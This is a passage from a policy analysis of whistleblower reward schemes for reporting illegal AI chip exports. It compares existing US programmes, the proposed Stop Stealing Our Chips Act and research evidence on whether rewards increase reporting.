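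Compliance officers are among the people most likely to notice diversion, as the holds on shipments at Supermicro suggest. FinCEN has proposed that compliance staff, auditors and directors would qualify for an award only if they waited 120 days after learning of a violation before reporting it. The delay would give the company time to investigate and report the violation itself.

Many of the Supermicro servers allegedly went to China within a few weeks, so a compliance officer who waited 120 days would have reported them too late.

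The Justice Department's pilot has a similar restriction, but compliance staff can report immediately if they reasonably believe this is necessary to prevent a crime likely to harm national security. The government justifies its chip controls on national security grounds, so a compliance officer who saw servers leaving for China would have a good argument for using this exception. FinCEN's explanation of its own waiting period includes no such exception.

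### Small payments when prosecutors bring charges

On 20 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, which offers a flat bounty of $10,000 to $30,000 for a tip that leads to criminal charges. The department can pay once the charges become public. According to The Legal 500, the whistleblower can receive the money even if the fraud failed, the loss was small or the defendant is never convicted. The whistleblower can also claim a larger award from another programme later.

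The Treasury has committed $25 million to the programme, enough for about 830 rewards of $30,000.

The manager would get no reward, because the programme covers only fraud in health care and in certain federal programmes, such as food assistance and student aid. The department may add other kinds of fraud, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Developments In DOJ Whistleblower Policies And HHS Disclosures* (2026). The department set up the programme under a general power to pay rewards, so it could probably create one for smuggled chips without a new law from Congress.

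Paying whistleblowers when charges are filed would suit smuggling cases that yield little money, but these sums are too small to persuade the manager to report. Even a guaranteed $30,000 would cover only a twentieth of the manager's expected loss of $600,000 from retaliation. That amount might persuade a freight handler who could easily find another job.

### Suits under the False Claims Act

In a qui tam suit, the manager would sue her employer herself. She would file her complaint under seal, which keeps it secret for at least 60 days while the Justice Department decides whether to take over the case. If the department declined, she could continue alone. A defendant who loses must pay three times the government's damages plus a penalty for each violation, and the whistleblower receives up to 30 per cent of the proceeds.

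The False Claims Act covers cheating the government out of money, which smuggling a server to China does not normally do. The whistleblower's employer might eventually have to pay a BIS fine, but it is hard to call that fine an unpaid debt before BIS has imposed it.

The manager would have a better case if the scheme also involved unpaid tariffs or false claims under a federal contract. If her employer had evaded $5 million in tariffs on imported parts, that sum would be tripled to $15 million, and her share could be up to $4.5 million before any separate penalties. Quinn describes three customs settlements from July and August 2025, worth between $4.9 million and $12.4 million. However, her reward would be for exposing the unpaid tariffs, so a smuggler who paid every tariff would be safe from this kind of suit.

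#### Are qui tam suits constitutional?

Defendants have been asking the courts to strike down qui tam suits altogether. The best-known challenge arose from a 2019 suit by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor. She accused her employer and related companies of submitting false diagnosis codes to get more money from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed the case, reasoning that anyone who enforces the law on behalf of the United States is a federal officer and must be appointed by the president.

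The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit overturned that decision on 1 September 2026. A federal officer must hold a continuing position. Judge Branch (2026) concluded in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* that a whistleblower does not hold one, because the role lasts for one case, brings at most a single payment and cannot pass to a replacement.

The appeals court sent two other arguments back to the Florida court. One is that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so private citizens cannot use it. The other is that the president has too little control over these suits to fulfil the duty to see that the laws are faithfully carried out.

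The issue could still reach the Supreme Court. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* notes that three justices said in 2023 that there were substantial arguments against qui tam suits, although the Court declined to take up the question in May 2026. Another challenge is before the Fifth Circuit. The Third Circuit heard one in March 2026 and then referred the parties to mediation. The Third Circuit case involves the largest judgment ever in a False Claims Act suit that the government did not join, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality*.

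The government can already have a qui tam suit dismissed after first declining to take part in it. The Justice Department did this in a suit over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, and Judge Willett (2026) upheld the dismissal for the Fifth Circuit in a separate ruling on 13 November 2026, *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C*. If Congress allowed qui tam suits for export violations, a similar power would let officials end a suit that threatened an intelligence source. But any such law would face the same constitutional challenges.

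### A British comparison

The UK has a similar mismatch. In November 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, began offering informants 15 to 30 per cent of the extra tax it collects because of their information, if that tax comes to at least £1.5 million. The calculation excludes penalties and interest, and HMRC decides case by case whether to pay.

HMRC also investigates breaches of British export controls, but these percentages apply only to tax. Suppose a London reseller smuggles servers to China and hides the profits. If HMRC recovers £4 million in unpaid tax, the informant could receive between £600,000 and £1.2 million. A tip about the same servers would not qualify if the reseller had declared its profits and paid its tax.

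### Which chip cases can earn a reward today

The manager's reward would depend heavily on how the American authorities used her tip. The amounts below assume that they collect everything in full.

| What the authorities do | Could she earn a reward? |
|---|---|
| BIS fines her employer $50 million | No |
| BIS stops a shipment but nobody pays a fine | No |
| BIS fines her employer $50 million and the Treasury fines it $2 million for breaking sanctions | Yes: $5.2 million to $15.6 million from FinCEN, once its rule is final |
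| The Justice Department forfeits $50 million for export violations alone | Doubtful: up to $15 million if the department accepts the subject |
| The Justice Department charges a smuggler but collects nothing | No |
| The SEC collects $50 million because her employer misled investors | Yes: $5 million to $15 million |
| Her employer pays $15 million under the False Claims Act for evading tariffs | Yes: up to $4.5 million |

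The same gap exists for illegal remote access. BIS can fine a supplier that breaks the November 2026 rule, but an employee who reports the breach could earn a reward only if it also involved a sanctions, securities or other qualifying violation.

Probably nobody has yet received a reward for reporting smuggled AI chips. FinCEN is still working on its rule. The Justice Department was still saying in October 2026, more than two years after its pilot began, that award claim forms would be "available soon". An SEC award connected with chips could have gone unnoticed, because the SEC keeps whistleblowers' identities secret and usually does not reveal which case an award relates to.

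## How would the proposed US chip whistleblower programme work, and where would it fall short?

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would let BIS pay people who report export violations a share of the fines it collects. If the sales manager in the earlier example reported her employer and BIS collected a $50 million fine, she could receive between $5 million and $15 million, compared with nothing under current law.

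The Senate passed one version of the bill, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, on 20 May 2026. Thomas Kean, a Republican from New Jersey, proposed another to the House in June (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Most of the wording is the same, but only Kean's version would require BIS to pay whistleblowers.

Despite its name, the bill would cover all violations of the Export Control Reform Act and its regulations. These include illegal shipments of AI chips, illegal shipments of machine tools to Russia, and suppliers' violations of the November 2026 rule on remote access. The bill would not cover a covert training run unless someone also broke an export rule.

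### Where the bill stands

Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill in April 2025. That July, the Senate Appropriations Committee backed a proposal urging BIS to create such a programme itself, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). BIS still has no programme.

Kean introduced a House bill in November 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 1 in April 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. A month later, the Senate replaced the entire text of its own bill with a new version from Rounds and passed it the same day, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). The House still has to act on the Senate bill.

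With his June text, Kean tried to attach the programme to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The attempt seems to have failed at the first step. The House Rules Committee's July list of amendments eligible for a vote includes one from Kean on counter-drone research, but apparently not this one.

The final defence act for 2027 had not been published by 4 December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders have agreed to include three other chip bills. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. The same three bills were already in the Senate's draft, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Neither article mentions whistleblower rewards, so the programme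 is probably not in the final act, although it could still be added late.

The House could also pass the Senate bill separately. If it does not do so before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### How a report would lead to a payment

Anyone could report, alone or with others. Foreigners would qualify, including a warehouse worker in Malaysia or an engineer in Shenzhen. The bill excludes US federal employees who report as part of their job, and individuals on certain government blacklists. The Senate text adds BIS's Entity List. That should not exclude employees of a listed company such as Huawei, because the list names only the company. FinCEN proposes to exclude foreign officials, but neither text of the bill does, so a Malaysian customs officer could apply.

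BIS would have 120 days from the law's enactment to open a secure online portal. A whistleblower could report anonymously, with or without a lawyer, but BIS could require her name before paying her. Reports could cover goods about to be exported, so she could warn BIS before a shipment leaves.

BIS would then have 60 days to decide whether the report was credible. If it was, BIS would have to open a formal investigation and finish it within "a reasonable amount of time". People who repeatedly sent reports that were not credible could lose the right to send more.

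The Senate text requires BIS to update the whistleblower at least every 90 days. The House text requires a first update within 60 days and later ones every 180 days. But BIS can leave out sensitive details, and under the Senate text it does not have to confirm that an investigation exists, so some whistleblowers could wait years and learn very little.

To earn an award, the whistleblower must provide original information that leads to a fine. The award is 10 to 30 per cent of what the government collects, depending on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. Compliance staff generally have to raise the problem internally and wait 120 days first.

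The two texts differ on several points that an insider would want to know about.

| Question | Senate text | House text |
|---|---|---|
| Does BIS have to pay? | No | Yes, if the fine exceeds $1 million |
| Can a smaller fine earn an award? | Yes | No |
| Does the programme cover violations from before the law? | Not stated | Yes, if the report comes after enactment |
| Can penalties won by other agencies count? | Not stated | Yes, at BIS's discretion |
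| How do people who report together share an award? | Equally | BIS decides |
| Must the whistleblower swear that the report is true? | Yes, to receive an award | Not stated |

According to IAPS, the original bill also had the $1 million threshold. Removing it helps people who know about small cases. If BIS collected $800,000 from a minor exporter, the Senate text would allow an award of $80,000 to $240,000, while the House text would allow none.

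The House text is much better for the manager because it would require BIS to pay her. In the earlier example, halving her chance of payment was enough to keep her quiet, so she would not report if she expected BIS to refuse half of all deserving claims. Neither text mentions a right of appeal.

Both texts also describe a programme that rewards tips leading to fines or forfeited property, but the formula for awards counts only fines. If the manager's tip led agents to seize $20 million of servers at an airport and nobody paid a fine, she would apparently receive nothing.

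### What a TSMC insider could have earned

Awards under the programme could be large. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million AI chip dies from TSMC through front companies, according to the think tank IAPS, and TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion. IAPS calculates that a whistleblower could have received 30 per cent of that fine, or $300 million.

In *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, Grunewald (2025) of IAPS gave an earlier estimate of more than $150 million, assuming that the insider reported when TSMC had made only half the dies. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so halving the number of dies would halve the maximum fine, to $500 million. An award of 30 per cent would then be $150 million.

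Both figures assume that TSMC pays the fine in full and the whistleblower gets the highest possible share. At the minimum share of 10 per cent, the awards would be $100 million and $50 million. If BIS settled for $200 million, the award would be at most $60 million.

TechInsights, the company that discovered the violation, could not have received an award because only individuals can. It is therefore doubtful that the $300 million could have gone to "those who discovered" the violation, as IAPS says. A TechInsights analyst who had gone straight to BIS might have qualified. A more likely candidate would have been an employee of TSMC or of the company that ordered the dies, who could have spoken up much earlier.

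Percentage rewards give insiders a reason to wait. In this case, waiting until TSMC had made all the dies could have doubled the award. BIS has to consider timeliness, so it could remove that advantage by cutting the late reporter's share to 15 per cent. But neither text specifies how much a delay would reduce the award, so an insider might still risk waiting.

### Can irregular fines pay for the programme?

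Awards and running costs would come from a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund. BIS's income from fines varies widely. Annual penalties since the 2011 financial year have ranged from $2.4 million to more than $1 billion, with a median of $29 million, according to IAPS. Grunewald gives an inflation-adjusted median of $13 million since 1996. Both figures include criminal and civil penalties.

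Under both current texts, the fund would start empty because it would receive only fines from cases that began with a whistleblower's information or depended on it. Grunewald and IAPS argue that BIS's existing fines would be enough to get the programme going within a year or two, but those fines would not go into the fund.

The Senate text deals with this by requiring BIS to pay the start-up costs from its ordinary budget, which was $191 million in the 2025 financial year. The House text requires BIS to pay for publicity from its budget but does not specify who pays the other early costs.

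The awards should be affordable, because each is at most 30 per cent of a fine the government has already collected, but staff are harder to fund. If a quarter of all penalties come from whistleblower cases and the average award is 20 per cent of the penalty, the fund would take in about $7.3 million in a median year and pay out $1.5 million in awards, leaving $5.8 million to run the programme. In a year as bad as the worst since 2011, it would have about $480,000 left, perhaps enough for two or three employees.

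Savings from years with large fines could cover awards in years with small ones. The House text suits such irregular income much better because it lets the fund keep at least $100 million, while the Senate text sends whatever is left at the end of each year to the Treasury, apart from money set aside for outstanding awards.

### Would BIS chase fines for the money?

Both texts let BIS spend the fund on export enforcement in general once it has paid all outstanding awards. IAPS warns that this could tempt BIS to pursue unjust penalties, and recommends limiting the fund to awards and the programme's core work.

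BIS would also have a reason to keep awards small. On a $50 million fine, paying the manager 10 per cent instead of 30 per cent would leave BIS with an extra $10 million. That is about 4 per cent of its 2026 budget, which is roughly $235 million after a 23 per cent increase. The Senate text would let BIS refuse to pay her at all and keep the whole sum available for enforcement until the end of the year.

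The $100 million reserve in the House text makes the fund more stable, but it also gives BIS more to gain from large fines. Congress could keep the reserve and remove that incentive by following IAPS's advice on how BIS may spend the money.

### Small resellers abroad

Grunewald considers small foreign resellers the most important problem with the programme. Suppose a reseller in Singapore illegally ships servers worth $100 million to China. BIS could fine it up to $200 million, so in theory the largest award would be $60 million. If the reseller had only $2 million and BIS collected all of it, the largest award would be $600,000. BIS might collect nothing, because collecting a fine from a company with no American presence can require help from a foreign government.

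Grunewald and IAPS reply that many of the companies involved are large and have American assets or customers. That is true of TSMC and the big server makers, so there is good reason to expect some successful cases, but it doesn't help an employee whose only evidence is against the reseller.

But a reseller's employee may also know what its supplier knew. Grunewald notes that BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil fines without evidence that a company knew about the violation. An email from an American salesperson discussing the servers' real destination could provide that evidence. BIS could then fine a company that can pay.

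Employees in poorer countries may also need smaller rewards. In the earlier example, the manager's expected reward for reporting a reseller with $2 million was about $27,000, far below her expected loss. If a clerk at the reseller earned $15,000 a year and had a 40 per cent chance of losing four years' pay, her expected loss would be $24,000, so the same reward would just about persuade her. This leaves out threats to her safety and possible prosecution at home, either of which could easily outweigh the $3,000 difference.

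A flat bounty would not depend on what the reseller could pay, but the bill has no such option.

### Too few investigators

More reports are of little use if nobody has time to follow them up. According to Grunewald, one BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, including Singapore and Malaysia, in June 2025.

IAPS replies that insiders would provide better leads as well as more of them, and that BIS plans to hire more agents with its larger budget. The first point is persuasive, because an officer with a warehouse address and a list of serial numbers can check in one visit what might otherwise take months to find. The fund could also pay for investigating whistleblowers' reports, though only after the first fines arrive.

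Sorting the reports would still take a lot of work. If BIS received 1,000 a year and spent two working days on each, it would need about nine full-time employees for sorting alone. The 60-day deadline could also backfire, because BIS must open a formal investigation into every credible report, which would give overworked staff a reason to dismiss borderline ones as not credible.

### A reward that depends on BIS's willingness to act

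BIS would have to investigate credible reports, but it would not have to fine anyone, which might worry an insider. Suppose an employee of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that featured in press reports about missing chips, had records showing where the chips went. She could earn an award only if the government then fined Megaspeed or another company involved, and a thorough investigation might well examine what Nvidia, which designed the chips, knew about them.

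Such a case would be politically sensitive. The Korea Times reports that Senator Pete Ricketts has cited Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed as a national security concern. Eastland describes President Trump as a close ally of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and reports that the White House backed Nvidia's successful campaign against an earlier chip bill in 2025. The president also appoints the head of the Commerce Department, which includes BIS.

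None of this shows that BIS has been lenient with Megaspeed or Nvidia. Political pressure can also favour enforcement. Eastland reports that the Commerce Department issued the November rule on remote access at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. But the employee would have to guess how officials would treat her report, perhaps several years later and under the next administration. Neither text requires BIS to publish how many reports it receives, investigates or rewards, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was ignoring good reports.

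The Justice Department can prosecute export crimes, which offers a partial way around BIS. A criminal fine under the export control law would seem to qualify for an award under either text. However, the fund receives only fines from actions that the Commerce Department brings, a weakness IAPS pointed out in the original bill. BIS might therefore have to pay the award out of fines from other cases, and under the Senate text it could decline to pay. No award would be due if prosecutors won prison sentences and forfeited servers but no fine.

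### Protection from retaliation, at home and abroad

The bill would bar employers from dismissing, demoting, threatening or harassing a whistleblower for reporting. A victim could sue in federal court for her old job, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. If the manager earned $200,000 a year and was out of work for three years, she could recover $1.2 million plus interest. That would cover most of the $1.5 million loss in the earlier example, but only if she won and her employer could pay.

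The Senate text may not protect people who tell only their employer. It forbids retaliation against a whistleblower for reporting internally, but defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Commerce Department. A company could fire an employee after she complained to her boss but before she contacted the department, then argue that she was never a whistleblower. The Supreme Court accepted that argument in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), which concerned similar wording in the SEC's whistleblower law.

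The House text fixes this by expressly protecting people who have reported only internally. It also forbids employers to stop anyone from contacting the Commerce Department about a possible violation, which should cover confidentiality agreements that prohibit such contact.

Neither text deals with retaliation in other countries. American courts presume that a law applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise. In *Liu v. Siemens* (2014), Meng-Lin Liu, a compliance officer for Siemens in China, alleged that the German company fired him after he raised concerns about corrupt payments in China and North Korea. A federal appeals court in New York ruled that the SEC law's ban on retaliation did not cover him because the events took place abroad, even though investors could trade Siemens shares in New York.

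A court would probably treat the chip bill the same way. Both texts expressly let foreigners earn rewards, but their retaliation sections contain no provision on conduct abroad. A clerk at a reseller in Kuala Lumpur could therefore qualify for an award and still have no remedy in an American court if her employer fired her. IAPS says most export violations happen abroad, so many of the most useful whistleblowers would be in her position.

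Anonymity would be her best protection, but it has limits too. BIS could give foreign police information that identifies her, under whatever confidentiality terms it considered appropriate. It might have to, because it would need local police to search a warehouse in Malaysia. But a clerk who suspected that her employer had friends in the police would have good reason to stay silent.

### The industry's case for internal reporting

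The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has said its members already let employees report illegal diversion internally and anonymously. IAPS notes that the association has not said which members do this.

Internal reporting is faster than reporting to BIS. A company can hold a shipment the same afternoon it receives a report, while BIS would have up to 60 days just to decide whether the report was credible. Companies might also worry that large rewards would lead employees to exaggerate or to save their information for BIS. Grunewald accepts that the prospect of a reward could tempt some people to do this, even if they had little chance of getting one.

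Most whistleblowers would probably still tell their employers first. According to IAPS, three-quarters of SEC whistleblowers did so in the 2021 financial year. But internal channels depend on managers who want to stop the violation, and some senior people at Supermicro allegedly did not.

The Senate text could unintentionally discourage internal reporting. Suppose the manager tells her compliance department, which investigates and reports the violation to BIS before she does. Her report may then no longer count as original information, because BIS already has it from another source. The SEC avoids this problem by letting whistleblowers receive awards even if their company reports itself after an internal complaint, as Grunewald explains. The House text has an exception for a whistleblower who was the original source. It would also let BIS consider other factors when setting an award, which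 could include whether she warned her employer first. Chip companies that want to hear about problems before the government does therefore have good reason to prefer the House text, even though it would oblige BIS to pay awards.

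## Do rewards bring in more and better reports?

The chip bill is based on the assumption that paying insiders will bring BIS reports it would not otherwise receive. This is hard to test, because agencies usually keep tips secret and nobody can count the people who knew about a violation and kept quiet. Researchers have therefore relied heavily on cases brought under the False Claims Act. A whistleblower who wants a reward under that law must sue, and many of these lawsuits eventually become public.

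The evidence suggests that larger rewards bring in more reports, and the extra reports seem to be no worse than the rest. But the best estimate of the increase is fairly small, and it measures the effect of raising already generous rewards.

### Employees in health care and in other industries

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They took the cases from shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, leaving out suits that judges dismissed or companies settled for less than $3 million. They read about 800 news articles per case to work out who had first exposed the fraud.

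Company management or boards revealed some of the frauds. Of the other 152, employees exposed 26, or 17 per cent, more than any other group. The SEC exposed 10. The true number for employees may be higher, since some of the journalists and investors credited with exposing frauds could have had secret tips from insiders.

The False Claims Act often applies in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of health-care frauds (7 of 17), compared with 14 per cent of frauds in other industries (19 of 135). A gap this wide would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.005).

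Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards, and the researchers checked two of the other differences. Employees in regulated industries as a whole were no more likely to expose fraud. Employees in industries with fewer layers of management were more likely to, but allowing for this did not shrink the gap. Other explanations remain possible, such as a nurse reporting false bills because she is worried about the patients. The sample is also small. If employees had exposed four of the 17 health-care frauds, their share would have been only 24 per cent.

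The rewards in this sample were very large. Whistleblowers in three False Claims Act cases that had already settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what a $100,000 reward would do.

Legal protection seems to have achieved less. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies from retaliation for reporting fraud. Employees exposed 18 per cent of the frauds that ended before the law and 13 per cent of those that ended after it. There is no sign here that protection helped, but the second figure is based on only five employees, so it does not prove that protection fails.

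### What happened when courts raised the rewards

A better test would raise rewards in some places and leave them alone in others. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, found one in the American court system. A federal appeals court binds only the trial courts in its own region, so its rulings can make whistleblowing more profitable there than elsewhere. The researchers used three such rulings:

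- In 1994, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, decided that the Justice Department could not block a settlement in a suit it had declined to join.
- In 2002, the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, allowed damages larger than the amount in the whistleblower's original complaint.
- In 2007, the Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, allowed penalties far larger than the damages.

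The study used records of 5,138 False Claims Act suits that whistleblowers filed between 1994 and 2012. For each ruling, it compared the change in the affected region with the change in the rest of the country.

The number of suits rose by 6.9 per cent. An average trial court received only about three of these suits a year, so the increase was roughly one extra suit per court every four or five years. Across all 94 trial courts, the same increase would add about 19 suits a year.

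The extra suits do not seem to have been weak. After the rulings, the Justice Department spent 36.5 per cent longer investigating the average suit. The share of suits it joined rose by about 3 percentage points, as did the share that ended in a settlement. If larger rewards had mainly attracted weak suits, the department would probably have rejected more suits quickly.

The 1994 ruling weakens this evidence on quality because it removed an official veto over settlements, which could have made them easier to reach even if the suits were no better. The researchers also point out that the department might have joined more cases in that region to stop whistleblowers and defendants from making deals at its expense.

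The evidence on the number of suits is stronger. The researchers found no fall in suits in other courts, as there would have been if whistleblowers had just moved their suits to the more generous ones. The rulings also had a significantly smaller effect on fraud suits that the Justice Department had started without a whistleblower, which suggests that the results do not simply reflect a busier department. But there were only three rulings, and about 2,500 suits from the period were still secret.

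The False Claims Act already offered whistleblowers 15 to 30 per cent before these rulings, whereas BIS would go from offering nothing to offering as much as 30 per cent. That could have a much larger effect than 6.9 per cent, but we can't tell from the study how much larger.

### What whistleblowing did to careers

The 82 per cent retaliation figure mentioned earlier comes from Dyck and colleagues and represents 14 of 17 people. Dey and colleagues followed a much larger group and found less damage.

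They first read the lawsuits of 897 employees who had complained internally, to see how their employers had reacted. Employers had fired 37 per cent of them, close to the 40 per cent chance of retaliation assumed for the sales manager in the earlier example. Others described harassment, threats or demotion, and only about 20 per cent reported no retaliation.

The researchers then looked up 89 whistleblowers on a professional networking site. On average, they had a gap of 1.1 years before their next job. That job was at least as good as the old one for 52 per cent and worse for 10 per cent. Most of the others had become self-employed or gave too little information to tell. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep an online profile, so these figures are probably too optimistic.

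To avoid this problem, the researchers searched public records for up to 1,168 whistleblowers and compared them with colleagues of the same gender, similar age and similar position. The whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3 to 8.6 per cent lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500, one, five and ten years after filing. They were no more likely to go bankrupt, and the researchers found no meaningful difference in divorces.

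The income figure is only a rough guide, because the researchers could not see anyone's pay and used the median income of each person's neighbourhood instead. A whistleblower who took a large pay cut but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost no income.

The expected reward was about $140,000, based on an 18.5 per cent chance of settlement, an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20 per cent share. More than four-fifths of whistleblowers would receive nothing, and the rest would wait an average of four years.

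At 8 per cent interest, losing $6,500 a year in income for 20 years is equivalent to losing about $64,000 today. A reward of $140,000 paid in four years is worth about $103,000 today, or $69,000 after a lawyer takes a third. The average whistleblower therefore gains about $5,000, before counting any time out of work.

The manager's assumed loss of $1.5 million looks too high for an ordinary employee but may be realistic for someone senior. Dey and colleagues had online profiles for only six upper managers, and suspect the expected reward is too small to persuade such people to sue.

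### Do insiders lead to bigger penalties?

An insider can also help investigators who already have a case. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, studied SEC and Justice Department cases against companies that had published misleading accounts. They identified many of the whistleblowers from retaliation complaints to the federal workplace safety agency, which passes them to the SEC.

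Penalties were much higher when a whistleblower was involved. Arizona State University's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) estimates that companies faced penalties of $30.5 million with a whistleblower and $8.7 million without one, while employees received prison sentences of 42 months instead of 22. Regulators also began enforcement proceedings sooner in cases with a whistleblower.

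Only 13 of the 148 whistleblower cases involved someone who complained before the authorities began investigating. In the other 135, the whistleblower could at most have strengthened an existing investigation, and the researchers could not see whether officials had used the information.

The dollar figures are not robust either. *Are a Few Huge Outcomes Distorting Financial Misconduct Research?* (Kuvvet, 2019) argues that 11 extreme cases, the top 1 per cent, produce the results. In *A Response to "Are a Few Huge Outcomes Distorting Financial Misconduct Research?"*, the researchers deny that their findings depend solely on such cases. But an earlier version of their work, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015), put the increase in company penalties at $77 million, more than three times the later estimate. That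 version covered cases from 1978 to 2012.

Kuvvet's other objection is more serious. The worst frauds probably attract both whistleblowers and heavy penalties, so the severity of the fraud may explain why the two occur together. The researchers adjusted for many signs of severity, but they could not measure everything a prosecutor would know.

Call and colleagues make clear that their study does not test rewards either. Most of the complaints predate the SEC's reward programme. At best, the study shows that insiders' information is useful once an agency has it. That would matter in chip cases, where BIS may need an insider's evidence of what a seller knew.

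### Tips and awards at the SEC

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the financial year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Two people sent about 12,000 of them. Without those two, the total was about 15,000, compared with about 3,000 in 2012, the programme's first full year.

Rewards probably caused some of this growth, but we can't tell how much from the totals. The SEC offered the same 10 to 30 per cent throughout, so other changes must also have contributed, such as wider publicity and new subjects to complain about. Cryptocurrency, for example, accounted for 7 per cent of tips in 2025.

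Awards, by contrast, have fallen. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) records more than $255 million in awards to 47 people. In 2025, the SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people, so the average award fell from about $5.4 million to $1.3 million.

*SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC's total for whistleblower awards in 2025 was the lowest since 2017, and that the SEC then rejected all 24 claims it decided in the last three months of 2025. By August 2026, the yearly total was running slightly ahead of 2025, but the average award was at a record low, according to *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026). Whistleblower Network News, which campaigns for whistleblowers, published both articles.

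A few huge awards can dominate a year's total, and most awards relate to tips from several years earlier, so the fall does not show that recent tips are worse. But it could make insiders less confident of being paid, and the SEC's other figures are not very encouraging either. In 2025 it refused awards to 275 people, and only about one in seven of those who received a final decision succeeded. One whistleblower who had saved investigators considerable time was granted an award but received no money, because the SEC had not yet collected any. The SEC also reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long to report.

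Jochnowitz, Singer and Birjandi, lawyers at a firm that represents whistleblowers, analysed about 3,149 SEC enforcement actions from 2011 to 2025 for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. All the actions carried sanctions above $1 million. Cases that involved poor or false company records accounted for $33.3 billion of the $55.8 billion in sanctions, and insider trading for $666 million.

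The reward programme may steer the SEC towards violations that leave a paper trail inside a company, because employees can document them. The data cannot confirm this, since the SEC does not reveal which cases began with a tip. Many of the record-keeping cases, for example, came from a campaign led by SEC examiners against bankers who discussed business on WhatsApp and similar apps. Accounting fraud is also more likely than insider trading to bring a fine of more than $1 million.

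If the lawyers are right, chip diversion should suit a reward programme quite well, because a distributor's staff handle orders, invoices, serial numbers and declarations about who will use the servers.

### Can payment drive out conscience?

Some people would report a crime without a reward but dislike being paid to do so. The payment weakens their moral reasons for acting, an effect psychologists and economists call motivational crowding out. In the earlier formula, the reward would reduce M, the value the insider places on seeing the violation reported.

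Suppose a freight clerk expects to lose $5,000 by reporting a shipment, but stopping it is worth $6,000 to her. She would report it without a reward. If the government offers her $500 and this makes her feel like a paid informer, stopping the shipment might be worth only $3,000 to her. Her total gain would then be $3,500, less than the $5,000 she expects to lose, so she would keep quiet. A reward of $10,000 would more than make up for the drop. Crowding out people's own motives for reporting is therefore mainly a danger with small rewards.

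*The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) found some evidence of this effect. It surveyed more than 2,000 American employees, who read about misconduct at work and said how they would respond under different laws. Some laws protected whistleblowers or required people to report, while others offered rewards or punished people who stayed silent.

When participants considered the misconduct morally serious, money did little to increase reporting, and a small reward could lead to less reporting than no reward. When the misconduct bothered them less, the size of the reward mattered more. Participants also thought money would influence other people more than themselves. This is a reason to be cautious about the results, since people may be reluctant to admit, even in a survey, that they would report a colleague for money.

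Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by using real payments. In *Whistleblowing: Incentives and Situational Determinants* (2018), Schmolke and Utikal let participants report another person's misconduct, and compared rewards with fines for silence and with a simple instruction to report. Financial incentives increased reporting. Reporting also depended on whether the misconduct had affected the potential whistleblower personally.

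Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) looked for crowding out more directly. In their experiment, the manager of a small mock firm could break the rules, which benefited the firm and harmed the public, and employees could report it. In some versions, members of the public could express approval or disapproval of the whistleblower. Rewards made employees considerably more likely to report and did not substantially weaken the influence of the public's opinions.

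The prospect of being judged by the public encouraged whistleblowing when the public understood the harm the misconduct caused, but discouraged it when the public did not. This could discourage people from reporting chip smuggling. The friends of a warehouse worker in Malaysia may see nothing wrong with selling servers to a Chinese company, particularly as the sale may not break any local law.

The results may differ because of the methods as much as the rewards. The survey participants had nothing to gain or lose, and the laboratory participants risked far less than a career. In *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, Spagnolo and Nyreröd review this research together with the field evidence and call the overall picture "rather encouraging". Spagnolo also helped run one of the experiments, so the review is not entirely independent.

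A large percentage reward seems unlikely to discourage many people from reporting. The Justice Department's new flat bounties for reporting fraud are a better test of whether a reward can do that, because they are much smaller.

### Do staff bypass their employers?

Companies worry that rewards will lead employees to take problems straight to the government, but about three-quarters or more of the SEC's whistleblowers had told their employers first or knew that managers were aware. The SEC can increase an award for someone who reports internally, though, which gives people a reason to do so.

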